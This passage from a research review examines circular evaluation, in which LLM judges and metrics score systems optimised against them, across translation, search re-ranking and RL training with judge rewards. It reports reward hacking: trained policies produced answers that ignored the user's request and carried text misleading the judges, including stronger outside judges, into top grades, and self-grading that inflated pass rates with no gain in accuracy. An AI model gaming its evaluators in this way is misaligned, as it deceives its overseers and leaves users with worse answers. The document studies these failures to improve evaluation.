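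Most of the distortion came from a minority of sentences. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for about 63 per cent of all sentences. But sentences whose chrF score did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Between two ordinary systems, a gap of that size would mean people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 per cent of the time. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT, the main annual translation contest.

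Language models used as judges showed the same pattern. When Prometheus 2, a judge with 7 billion parameters, selected translations from Chinese to English, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. A second judge, InstructScore, gave similar results. Each judge also scored the other's selections slightly above the greedy translations. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so the falls in COMET and chrF are only indirect evidence that quality did not rise.

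The effect was weaker when the metric influenced the system less directly. Pombal and colleagues used metrics to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a small model on each selection. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had selected. But nearly all the metrics, including the simple ones, scored models trained on metric-selected examples higher than a model trained on random ones. The improvement was therefore probably real, but the scores can't be used to determine which metric made the best selection.

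They also tried to correct the circular score with a method called MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET's score from other metrics' scores, using translations that COMET did not select. The prediction then replaces the COMET score. They tested the method by soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric's pairwise rankings of systems, and the confidence of those rankings, match people's. COMET reached 0.828 both with and without the correction. In comparisons with the strongest rivals, the correction raised accuracy from 0.678 to 0.685. The best of eighteen variants reached 0.866 over all rivals, but that figure is optimistic because the best variant was picked after seeing the human scores. This kind of correction is limited because the other metrics share some of COMET's bias.

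In the 2024 contest, a version of Tower-v2 that selected translations with COMET came first for every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. The automatic ranking used MetricX and CometKiwi rather than COMET, so the advantage had carried over to related metrics.

For 2025 the organisers added prompted language models to their panel of metrics, partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use metrics to select their outputs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entrants had used this new judge as a reward model. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. People rated it considerably below the best systems and put Gemini 2.5 Pro on top overall, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi,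 Artemova and colleagues, 2025). In the preliminary ranking for Egyptian Arabic, Gemini came eighth. A GPT-4.1 judge had scored it 84.5, against 75.0 for Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the trained metrics outweighed those scores. The rankings alone do not prove that tuning to the metrics caused the difference between the human and automatic results, because a metric can also misjudge a system that never used it.

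### Search results graded by their own re-ranker

A search engine returns a ranked list of results, which is usually scored with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). NDCG adds up the relevance grades of the results, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible list, so a perfect score is 1. People used to assign the grades, but a language-model judge such as Umbrela can now do so.

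The Umbrela experiment that Dietz and colleagues describe first appeared in Clarke and Dietz (2024), *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. It uses the 75 entries to a 2024 track of TREC, a series of search evaluations. Each entry returned 100 passages for each of 301 queries. Umbrela graded the results, and people graded them for 27 of the queries. For the entries as submitted, the system rankings based on Umbrela's grades and on human grades agreed well, and an analysis of the track had concluded that Umbrela could replace the human assessors.

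Clarke and Dietz sorted each entry's passages by Umbrela's grades, keeping the original order among ties. The sorted lists also scored higher with human grades. But twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades and only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

Sorting passages by Umbrela's grades removes every ordering mistake by Umbrela's own standard. A system can then lose points only by missing good passages, and the best systems had missed few, so their scores clustered just below 1. Generous grading may also explain part of the gap between these scores and the human scores. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) notes that language-model judges tend to grade documents more generously than people do, even without circularity.

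Clarke and Dietz measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings agree on the order of every pair of systems, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when they agree on none. They took the top systems by human grade.

| Systems compared | τ, lists as submitted | τ, lists re-sorted by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
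| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

A value of −0.40 among five systems means that Umbrela and the assessors disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. A random order would do at least as badly about 24 per cent of the time, and the human order is itself uncertain because it rests on only 27 queries. It is reasonable to conclude that Umbrela's score contained no usable information about which of the five was best.

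The simulation is an extreme case because the systems used the same grades they were later scored with. Clarke's team had also entered a system that was built to exploit an automatic judge but had no access to those grades. It collected passages from fifteen preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them with a different published prompt. It came fifth under Umbrela and 28th under the human assessors. A more ordinary entry from the same team re-ranked the track's baseline with a language model. This raised it from ninth to fourth under the human assessors and from seventh to third under Umbrela, so the automatic score was a fair guide in that case.

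### Re-rankers as judges

A *re-ranker* is a model that scores the documents from a quick first search and reorders them. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight re-rankers into judges in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, which let them measure circularity directly. A document counted as relevant if the re-ranker's score for it passed a threshold or, in two of the three model families, if the model answered "true". Each judge then graded nine systems: the ranking formula BM25 alone, and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers.

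Each judge generally gave its highest score to its own re-ranker and the next highest to others in the same family. The judge made from RankLLaMA-7B put RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and the judge made from RankLLaMA-13B reversed them. This advantage follows from the set-up, because a re-ranker sorts documents by a score s and its judge labels a document relevant when s exceeds a threshold t. Every document the judge labels relevant therefore ranks above every document it labels irrelevant, and no other order of the same documents can score higher. This would be true even if s were a random number attached to each document.

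That argument does not explain the preference for relatives, which suggests that models of one family make similar mistakes. A judge from another family was not necessarily neutral either. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA families, which score documents without written reasoning, rated each other second best and put the reasoning family, Rank1, much lower, sometimes close to BM25 alone. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had already found that language-model judges favour rankers built on language models. However, *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that a judge from a different family, combined with explicit grounding in source documents, withstood a system designed to exploit circular evaluation.

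Human grades confirm that re-ranking improved the results. On the 2019 queries, BM25 alone scored 0.248 on mean average precision, another measure of ranking quality, and the eight re-ranked versions scored between 0.399 and 0.457. Every re-ranker thus beat BM25 by at least 0.15, while the re-rankers differed from each other by less than 0.06. However, assessors had graded only 85 per cent of the top-ten results from Rank1-7B, against 96 per cent for RankLLaMA-7B, so Rank1's true quality may be higher than its score.

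These judges had done well in an ordinary validation on systems submitted to earlier TREC tracks. In about half of the comparisons, the judges that answered "true" or "false" matched the assessors' ranking of the systems as well as Umbrela did. A developer could not have predicted from that result alone what happened when a re-ranker graded itself.

### Why the best systems are the hardest to order

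In search, selection by the judge improved the results, as the judge's score indicated. In translation, the score on a single metric often rose without any improvement that people could detect, though ensembles of metrics produced real improvements. In both fields, the size of the reported gain was unreliable, and the ranking was least reliable near the top.

Suppose system A is truly better than system B by q points, and the judge inflates A's score by b points more than B's. The judge's scores then show a lead of q + b. If b is −3, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7, but a true lead of 1 point becomes a deficit of 2. Differences in inflation therefore matter most among the best systems, whose true qualities are closest together. Close systems are harder for any imperfect judge to rank, whether or not it is circular. In Clarke and Dietz's table, τ for the submitted lists already falls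 from 0.84 among the top 60 to 0.51 among the top 20, and circularity lowers the top-20 figure by only another 0.07. COMET's accuracy in the test of MintAdjust also fell, from 0.828 over all rivals to 0.678 against the strongest ones.

Better systems also gain less from selection. When a judge's errors are independent noise with half the variance of true quality, two thirds of a gain in score is real. If a better model's candidates are nearly equal in quality, so that the variance of quality is only a fifth of the variance of the errors, the share drops to one sixth. Kovacs and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their results differ from those of earlier studies, in which people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Older systems often wrote awkward sentences, and a metric that rewarded fluency could pick out better ones. Gemini's sentences were already fluent, so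 selection had less to improve and the loss of accuracy was easier to see.

References are also a problem once the system translates better than the person who wrote them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human reference never ranked first in the 2024 WMT evaluations based on detailed error marking, and that between 19 and 87 per cent of its segments contained errors. A metric that rewards similarity to the reference can therefore give a better translation a lower score.

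Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested how well metrics can still tell good translations apart. For each text, they drew eight translations from the 2025 contest and compared the metrics' rankings with human scores. The highest rank correlation (τ) for any standard metric was 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, close to chance. Some entrants had tuned their systems to such metrics, so the low figures may reflect that tuning as well as small differences in quality. Language models that compared translations in pairs did better, with τ up to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian.

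Wu and colleagues therefore chose Gemini 3.5 Flash to select the translations for their 2026 entry. The candidates came from GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 3.5 Flash itself, so for half of them the judge and the translator were equally capable. The human scores from 2025 are good evidence that Gemini can pick out better translations, but using Gemini to score the finished entry would again be circular. Hiding the evaluation from entrants offers some protection only if they cannot guess it. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, modified a question-answering system to suit a language-model judge and got near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the prompt or the list of expected facts, were leaked or predictable.

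## A judge stronger than the policy: Qwen judges and a Llama policy

In machine translation and search, the judge was often no more capable than the system it scored. According to the capability-gap defence, this caused the problems in those fields, and a much stronger judge would catch a weaker policy's mistakes and tricks.

The argument works best for questions with one short answer. Suppose the judge works out its own answer and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. Let a be the share of questions that the judge gets right. On those questions it accepts exactly the right answers, so all its errors fall on the remaining 1 − a. There it accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right ones. The inflation is therefore

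p − θ = (1 − a) · (m − r)

where m is the share of those remaining questions on which the policy gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and r is the share on which the policy is right. Neither can exceed 1, so the inflation cannot exceed 1 − a. A judge that solves 98 per cent of the questions can overstate the policy by at most two points, however long the policy trains against it.

This limit holds only when the task has one right answer and the policy's answer is the only part of its text that affects the verdict. Much of the work people give language models meets neither condition.

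### Judges that learned from a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges on general instructions without an answer key. They borrowed Gao and colleagues' gold-judge design and used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, as the gold judge. It graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these grades to train smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

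Some of these judges output only a grade, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost. They learned first by *distillation*, here meaning imitating the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded grades close to the gold judge's.

Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, and both the training judge and the gold judge graded the trained policies on 1,000 held-out instructions. The gold judge was far more capable than any of the policies, but it was less clear that the training judges were. The 4-billion-parameter judge had half as many parameters as the Llama policy, though it came from a newer generation of models and had specialised in grading.

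By the end of training, most policies received nearly the maximum grade of 9 from their training judge. For policies trained by grade-only judges of every size, the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell badly. With larger judges, the scores peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave a very different result. The gold judge's scores for their policies kept rising to the end. (With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge the scores still fell, though less than with its grade-only counterpart.)

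### Why agreement on a fixed test did not predict the outcome

A developer choosing between these judges would normally compare them on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues did so on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 100 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

| Training judge | Parameters | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of its policies |
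|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 14 billion | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Grade only, with rubrics | 14 billion | 89.7 | Similar decline |
| Reasoning, no distillation | 8 billion | 86.0 | Similar decline |
| Reasoning, low effort | 8 billion | 79.9 | Worse than at medium effort |
| Reasoning, medium effort | 8 billion | 86.0 | Worse than at high effort |
| Reasoning, high effort | 4 billion | 85.9 | Kept rising |
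| Reasoning, high effort | 8 billion | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The rubrics, lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each instruction, produced the judge with the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still exploited it. At the three effort levels, the judge wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning. More effort brought higher agreement and better gold scores, so agreement was somewhat useful as a guide. But the 4-billion-parameter judge with distillation and the 8-billion-parameter judge without it agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, and their policies had opposite outcomes.

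In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw something similar in mathematics after priming their starting policies with known tricks. The policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, and the less accurate one in a single run.

One reason is that training tries out so many answers. With at least 1,024 answers per step, the judge grades at least 1.2 million answers over 1,200 steps. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the judge gives it a top grade. Even if the policy never changed, this kind of answer would come up about twelve times during training. Each time, the algorithm rewards it, which makes it more frequent. A test set of 738 answers from the same starting policy would have a less than 1 per cent chance of containing an example. A judge can therefore have a serious flaw that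 barely affects its measured agreement.

### High scores for bad answers

The gold scores of policies trained by the high-effort reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, so Liu and colleagues read the answers. In all 100 examples they inspected from the Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the answer did not do what the user had asked and was full of text that misled the judge into giving a high grade. So the high gold scores did not mean that the reasoning judges had solved the problem. The gold judge already had instructions to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, and several rewrites of those instructions did not help.

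The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing requests, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it scored only 39.1 per cent.

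Liu and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with a reasoning judge of the same size that compared answers in pairs. The policy again misled the evaluation judge, GPT-4.1, and scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the hard prompts. GPT-4.1 had given its own answers to the hard prompts only 60.6 per cent against the same baseline.

Nobody collected human ratings of these answers, so we have only the researchers' reading of how bad they were. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Even so, the Llama results are hard to reconcile with the simple form of the defence. GPT-4.1 was much stronger than the policy, and it had the further advantage over a training judge that the policy had not trained on its verdicts.

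### Skill at a task and resistance to manipulation

The capability gap compares how well the judge and the policy do when each works alone, but the score depends on the judge's FPR on answers that training has selected because the judge accepts them. A judge that is far more capable than the policy may therefore still accept the policy's wrong answers.

The policy also has an easier task than the judge. The judge has to grade every kind of bad answer correctly, while the policy has to find only one kind that the judge scores highly. It can do this by trial and error, without understanding why the answer works. Because the judge is frozen, a trick that works once will usually keep working.

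The limit of 1 − a fails here because the judge reads the policy's whole answer. A language model receives its instructions, the question and the answer as one text, and anything in that text can affect its verdict. A judge that would solve the problem correctly on its own may accept a wrong solution after reading a persuasive argument for it. Skill at the task helps a judge catch errors of fact and reasoning, but a skilled judge may still be swayed by text written to influence the grade.

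Tricks that still work on a more careful judge may even be more likely to work on other judges. The answers that exploited the grade-only judges got low scores from the gold judge, whereas those that fooled the high-effort reasoning judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Wang found a weaker version of this pattern in school mathematics. He showed a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters wrong answers that policies had learned to write for Qwen judges. Answers learned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's FPR. Those learned against the two larger ones raised it by 7 to 36 per cent of the possible increase, although some of the answers learned against the largest judge had been wrongly counted as incorrect.

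### A gold judge is not independent of its pupil

An outside judge is a useful check if it rejects the wrong answers that the training judge accepts. After long training, most of the policy's wrong answers are of that kind, so the check depends on the outside judge's FPR on those answers. This FPR should be close to the outside judge's usual FPR if the two judges' errors are unrelated. But if the outside judge taught the training judge, they may make mostly the same errors.

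In Liu and colleagues' experiment, every fine-tuned judge learned from the gold judge's grades, but only those that also learned to imitate its reasoning produced policies whose gold scores stayed high. Liu and colleagues conclude that an effective judge needs access to this reasoning. The Llama policy's answers suggest a less favourable reading, in which the fine-tuned judges picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to exploit them could also exploit the gold judge. GPT-4.1 was not used to train any of the judges and was misled too, but it is also an OpenAI model and may share some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses.

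Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how such preferences pass from one model to another. They used two teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which each answered 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, the student, on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged the two students against each other. The *preference leakage score* measures how much more each judge favours its own student than the other judge does. The score would be 20 per cent if each judge gave its own student a win rate of 60 per cent and the other judge gave that student 40 per cent.

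| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data-writing model had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is the closest to the case where the gold judge taught the training judge, because the preference passed through an intermediate model and lost little of its strength. The preference did not come from judges recognising their students' work, since they did about as well as guessing when asked whether an answer came from their own student. But the answers did carry traces of their teachers, because a small classifier distinguished three students' answers with 82 per cent accuracy. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini.

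Two findings limit what the results imply for reinforcement learning. The score fell to 5.2 per cent when the student learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, through DPO, instead of copying the teacher's answers. DPO is closer than copying to training on a judge's verdicts, but this was a single pass over fixed data and involved far less search than 1,200 steps of GRPO. The score was also about zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3. The score compares two judges, so it cannot measure a preference they share.

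Choosing a judge from another company is not a reliable way out. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges with error rates of 8 per cent, the probability that one is wrong when the other is wrong is then

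0.08 + 0.56 · 0.92 ≈ 0.60

If the three judges' errors were independent, it would be 0.08. When the average correlation between judges' errors is ρ, n judges provide roughly as much information as n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges, which is about 1.4 for these three.

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models were nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small judges were right only 66 per cent of the time on average. The developer therefore has to choose between a strong second judge that shares many of the first one's errors and a weak one that makes many different errors.

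### When the policy catches up

A judge that is much stronger than the policy at the start of training may not stay stronger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that started slightly below its frozen judge's level at the task and quickly overtook it. They identified reward hacking by a falling correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth during training. According to Wang's account of their results, weakening the judge further made hacking start sooner.

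The formula for a judge that compares answers with its own shows what happens as a policy approaches and then exceeds the judge's ability. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judge with 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, using one model's answers as the key for the others. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options.

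Suppose a judge is right on 90 per cent of the questions. A weak policy is right on 20 per cent of the questions the judge gets wrong, and repeats the judge's mistake on 60 per cent of the rest of those. Then m, the share of the judge's failures on which the policy makes the same mistake, is 0.48, and the inflation is 0.1 · (0.48 − 0.20), or about +3 points. If a stronger policy is right on 60 per cent of the judge's failures and repeats the mistake at the same rate on the rest, m is 0.24 and the inflation is about −4 points. Kim and colleagues found the same change of sign. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

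Their models had not trained on the judge. A policy trained on the judge loses reward when it answers correctly and the judge is wrong, and gains reward for repeating the judge's mistake. If it learned to reproduce all the judge's answers, its score would be 100 per cent but its true quality would be 90 per cent. If the policy was already better than its judge, its true quality would fall even though its score rose.

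Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected from their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, this measure rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in more than 300 models after allowing for shared developers and architectures.

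Goel and colleagues had judges mark free-text answers without a key. Across nine judges, similarity to the judge was associated with higher grades, even at equal accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the two models' accuracies were 41 and 51 per cent respectively. Although Qwen2.5-72B was about ten times the size of Qwen2.5-7B, it seems to have overstated the smaller model's accuracy by some 30 points and ranked it above a better model. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues had no way to make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its ability.

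A judge may also be less accurate on newer models' answers because it was trained on those of older models. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to tell right from wrong solutions to olympiad-style problems. The older models, which wrote the training solutions, solved about 25 per cent of the problems on a first attempt, and the newer models solved about 45 per cent. In all nine combinations of base model and training method, judges trained on the older models' solutions were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' solutions.

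Much of the loss comes from the judges' unfamiliarity with the newer solutions, rather than from stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot. In eight of the nine combinations, judges trained on the newer solutions did better on those than on the older ones, and retraining on the newer solutions raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points. A policy that improves during training exposes its judge to the same change within a single run. Once the policy is as accurate as the judge, the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed for a direct measurement by at most about half.

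### What kind of gap could be enough

To test whether the gap itself protects a score, Wang paired two policies with judges of different sizes, so that a wide gap did not always mean a good judge. One comparison was between a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The first pair had the wider gap in both size and skill, but its judge reached half of the possible rise in FPR about 3.5 times sooner.

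The judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers before training was a better guide to how badly it would be fooled (correlation −0.69), although twelve pairings are too few to rule out a role for the gap. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less, but size was a poor guide across families. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with 37, 67 and 85 per cent of the possible rise in FPR against the same small policy. Even the best of them, Qwen2.5-7B, which had about 16 times as many parameters as the policy, went from accepting 16 per cent of the policy's wrong answers to accepting 47 per cent late in training. None of these judges wrote out any reasoning, so a modern reasoning judge might do better.

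Other evidence also favours strong judges. In Goel and colleagues' data, grades from more capable judges depended more on the graded model's true accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, larger judges and longer reasoning both led to higher gold scores before any decline.

The defence is most convincing when the judge is almost always right and the policy's text cannot influence it. For questions with one short answer, a developer can arrange this by having the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's work and using a program to compare the final answers. Inflation then stays between −(1 − a) and 1 − a, where a is the judge's accuracy, so it can grow by at most 2(1 − a) during training. If the judge is right 98 per cent of the time, at least 11 points of a reported 15-point gain are real. This accuracy must be measured with labels from outside the loop and must hold for the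 questions on which the policy is tested. The guarantee requires an accurate judge, and being stronger than the policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy, so the guarantee can still hold if the policy becomes as capable as the judge.

Open-ended work has no such limit, and a stronger judge there seems mainly to delay the decline. This is a reason to combine a good judge with light optimisation and to retrain the judge on the current policy's answers. Measuring how long the delay lasts requires a measure that does not share the judge's weaknesses. In the runs of Liu and colleagues, a falling gold score revealed the failure of the grade-only judges. The gold score did not fall for the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and its failure was discovered only because people read the answers.

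## A model trained on its own grading of school mathematics

When one model both writes the answers and grades them, the judge is no more capable than the policy. This is practical for developers because it needs neither an answer key nor a better model. Zhou tested the arrangement in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, mostly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. A simple program can check such answers, and Zhou used one to audit the judge.

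### One model in both roles

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model, now acting as the judge, read each problem with one answer and its working, and gave a score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. The judge had no reference answer, and its instructions told it to solve the problem independently.
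3. Where a problem had both accepted and rejected answers, Zhou paired one of each and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

For the audit, the model answered 1,319 test problems. The judge graded these answers as before, and the program compared them with an answer key not used in training or judging.

Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of right answers stayed at 0.20. A developer who saw only the circular score would have reported a false gain of 22 points. By the end, the judge's discrimination was only 0.06, which by the pass-rate formula means it accepted about 99 per cent of right answers and 93 per cent of wrong ones.

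The accuracy of 0.20 is low because Zhou deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning, switching off its thinking mode and asking for a short structured reply. When the same model could reason, it solved 93 per cent of the problems. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to a policy that is usually wrong. A model that reasoned normally about these problems would have given the judge far fewer wrong answers to accept.

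As a control, Zhou repeated the training using the answer key to assign rewards. Accuracy rose by only about 0.03, so the policy learned little even with perfect rewards. The strong evidence against the judge in the main experiment is therefore the rise in the pass rate, not the flat accuracy. Zhou concludes from the control that optimising against the judge caused the inflation, not the training algorithm.

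Larger models had the same problem, because the judge grew in size along with the policy. The table gives averages over three runs on a slightly easier subset of 128 test problems.

| Parameters of policy and judge | Right before training | Right after training | Pass rate after training | Inflation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 4 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
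| 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

The outcome also varied from run to run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no detectable change in accuracy, and the judge's false positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The answers became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14 per cent to at least 40. In the other two runs the pass rate did not rise, so a developer who tried the method only once could have concluded that it was safe.

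### How much room a task leaves for inflation

Inflation could be at most 1 − θ, which was 0.80 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and training brought inflation to 0.74. If the policy had reasoned and answered 93 per cent of the problems correctly, the limit would have been 0.07, even if the judge had accepted every answer.

A high θ therefore limits how much the score can be inflated, however good or bad the judge is, so a small inflation on an easy test is no evidence that the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers mostly train on tasks that the policy often gets wrong, since it has little to learn from the others, and those tasks leave the most room for inflation. School mathematics leaves little room for inflation with today's leading models, but problems at the edge of their ability leave as much room as these word problems did for a model that could not reason.

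Zhou found the same effect on harder tasks with reasoning switched on. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and then judged them itself. Hidden tests determined which programs worked. The model's verdicts were used for best-of-n selection, with no training. Going from one program per problem to the best of 16 raised inflation from 0.20 to 0.59, but raised the share of selected programs that passed the tests only from 0.27 to 0.29. The judge's pass rate therefore rose by about 40 percentage points. By the usual formula, best-of-16 moves a policy by at most 1.84 nats, so this was light optimisation by the standards of Gao and colleagues.

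On 30 competition mathematics problems, Ministral-3-8B chose among 16 of its own answers to each problem, and the inflation reached 0.35. This evidence is weaker because about a third of the answers had no readable final result.

### Plausible answers and correct answers

In Zhou's explanation, a judge that reads a finished answer rates how plausible it looks, regardless of its instructions. Among ordinary answers, the plausible ones are more often correct, so the judge seems competent. Training then favours wrong answers that look plausible, and plausibility stops being a reliable sign of correctness.

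The effect of wording on the judges supports this explanation. Zhou had a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters grade the 1,920 programs twice, once with a strict version of the instructions and once with a lenient one. For the best of 16, the judge's score was 11 points below the true pass rate with the strict version and 72 points above it with the lenient one. In a related test on single programs, the same judge rejected 90 per cent of the working programs under strict instructions and accepted 92 per cent of the broken ones under more lenient instructions. The wording changed how many programs the judge accepted, but it could not tell good programs from bad under either version.

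Judges also tend to accept too many answers even when no model has been trained against them. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven language models marked other models' answers in seven datasets, including general knowledge, mathematics and writing. On average, each judge's acceptance rate was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were right.

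### Panels of judges

Zhou tested whether judges from other companies would catch the trained policy's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48 per cent of wrong answers before the policy was trained and 57 per cent afterwards. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure rose from 76 to 92 per cent. Neither model was used in the training. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 77 per cent.

A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all did still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers in one run, and 65 per cent on average over three runs. In that run the strictest judge alone accepted 57 per cent, so requiring the other two to agree lowered the rate by only two percentage points. Training had produced many of these shared mistakes. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted after the first round, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted before.

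A simple model explains why a panel fails like this. Suppose each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer depends only on how plausible it looks. Half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts those with probability 0.9. The other half look clumsy, and each judge accepts those with probability 0.1. Every judge then has an FPR of 0.5, so a developer who assumed independent errors would expect all three to accept a wrong answer with probability 0.5³, or about 0.13. The true figure is

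(0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.37

If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate at which the panel accepts wrong answers becomes 0.9³, or 0.73. Zhou proves more generally that if each judge becomes certain to accept an answer as its plausibility increases, then so does the panel. This holds for every voting rule under which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

Training on the panel's verdict made the problem worse. The policy's true accuracy did not change, but it learned to satisfy all three judges together, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which was outside the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

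Shared mistakes weaken a panel even on answers that nobody has optimised. Hossain and colleagues built ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, and the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent can change the conclusion of a comparison. In one category of questions, 28 per cent of repeated samples of 100 answer pairs showed a difference that was significant when every vote counted as a separate observation but not when every pair counted once. Adding the five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's independent information, but a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was still slightly more accurate.

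### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is for the judge to write down its own answer before it uses the policy's, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two match. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it reached the same wrong answer itself, so its false positive rate is at most 1 minus its accuracy on the problems that the policy gets wrong. These are usually the harder problems, so calculating the limit from the judge's overall accuracy can make it look lower than it is.

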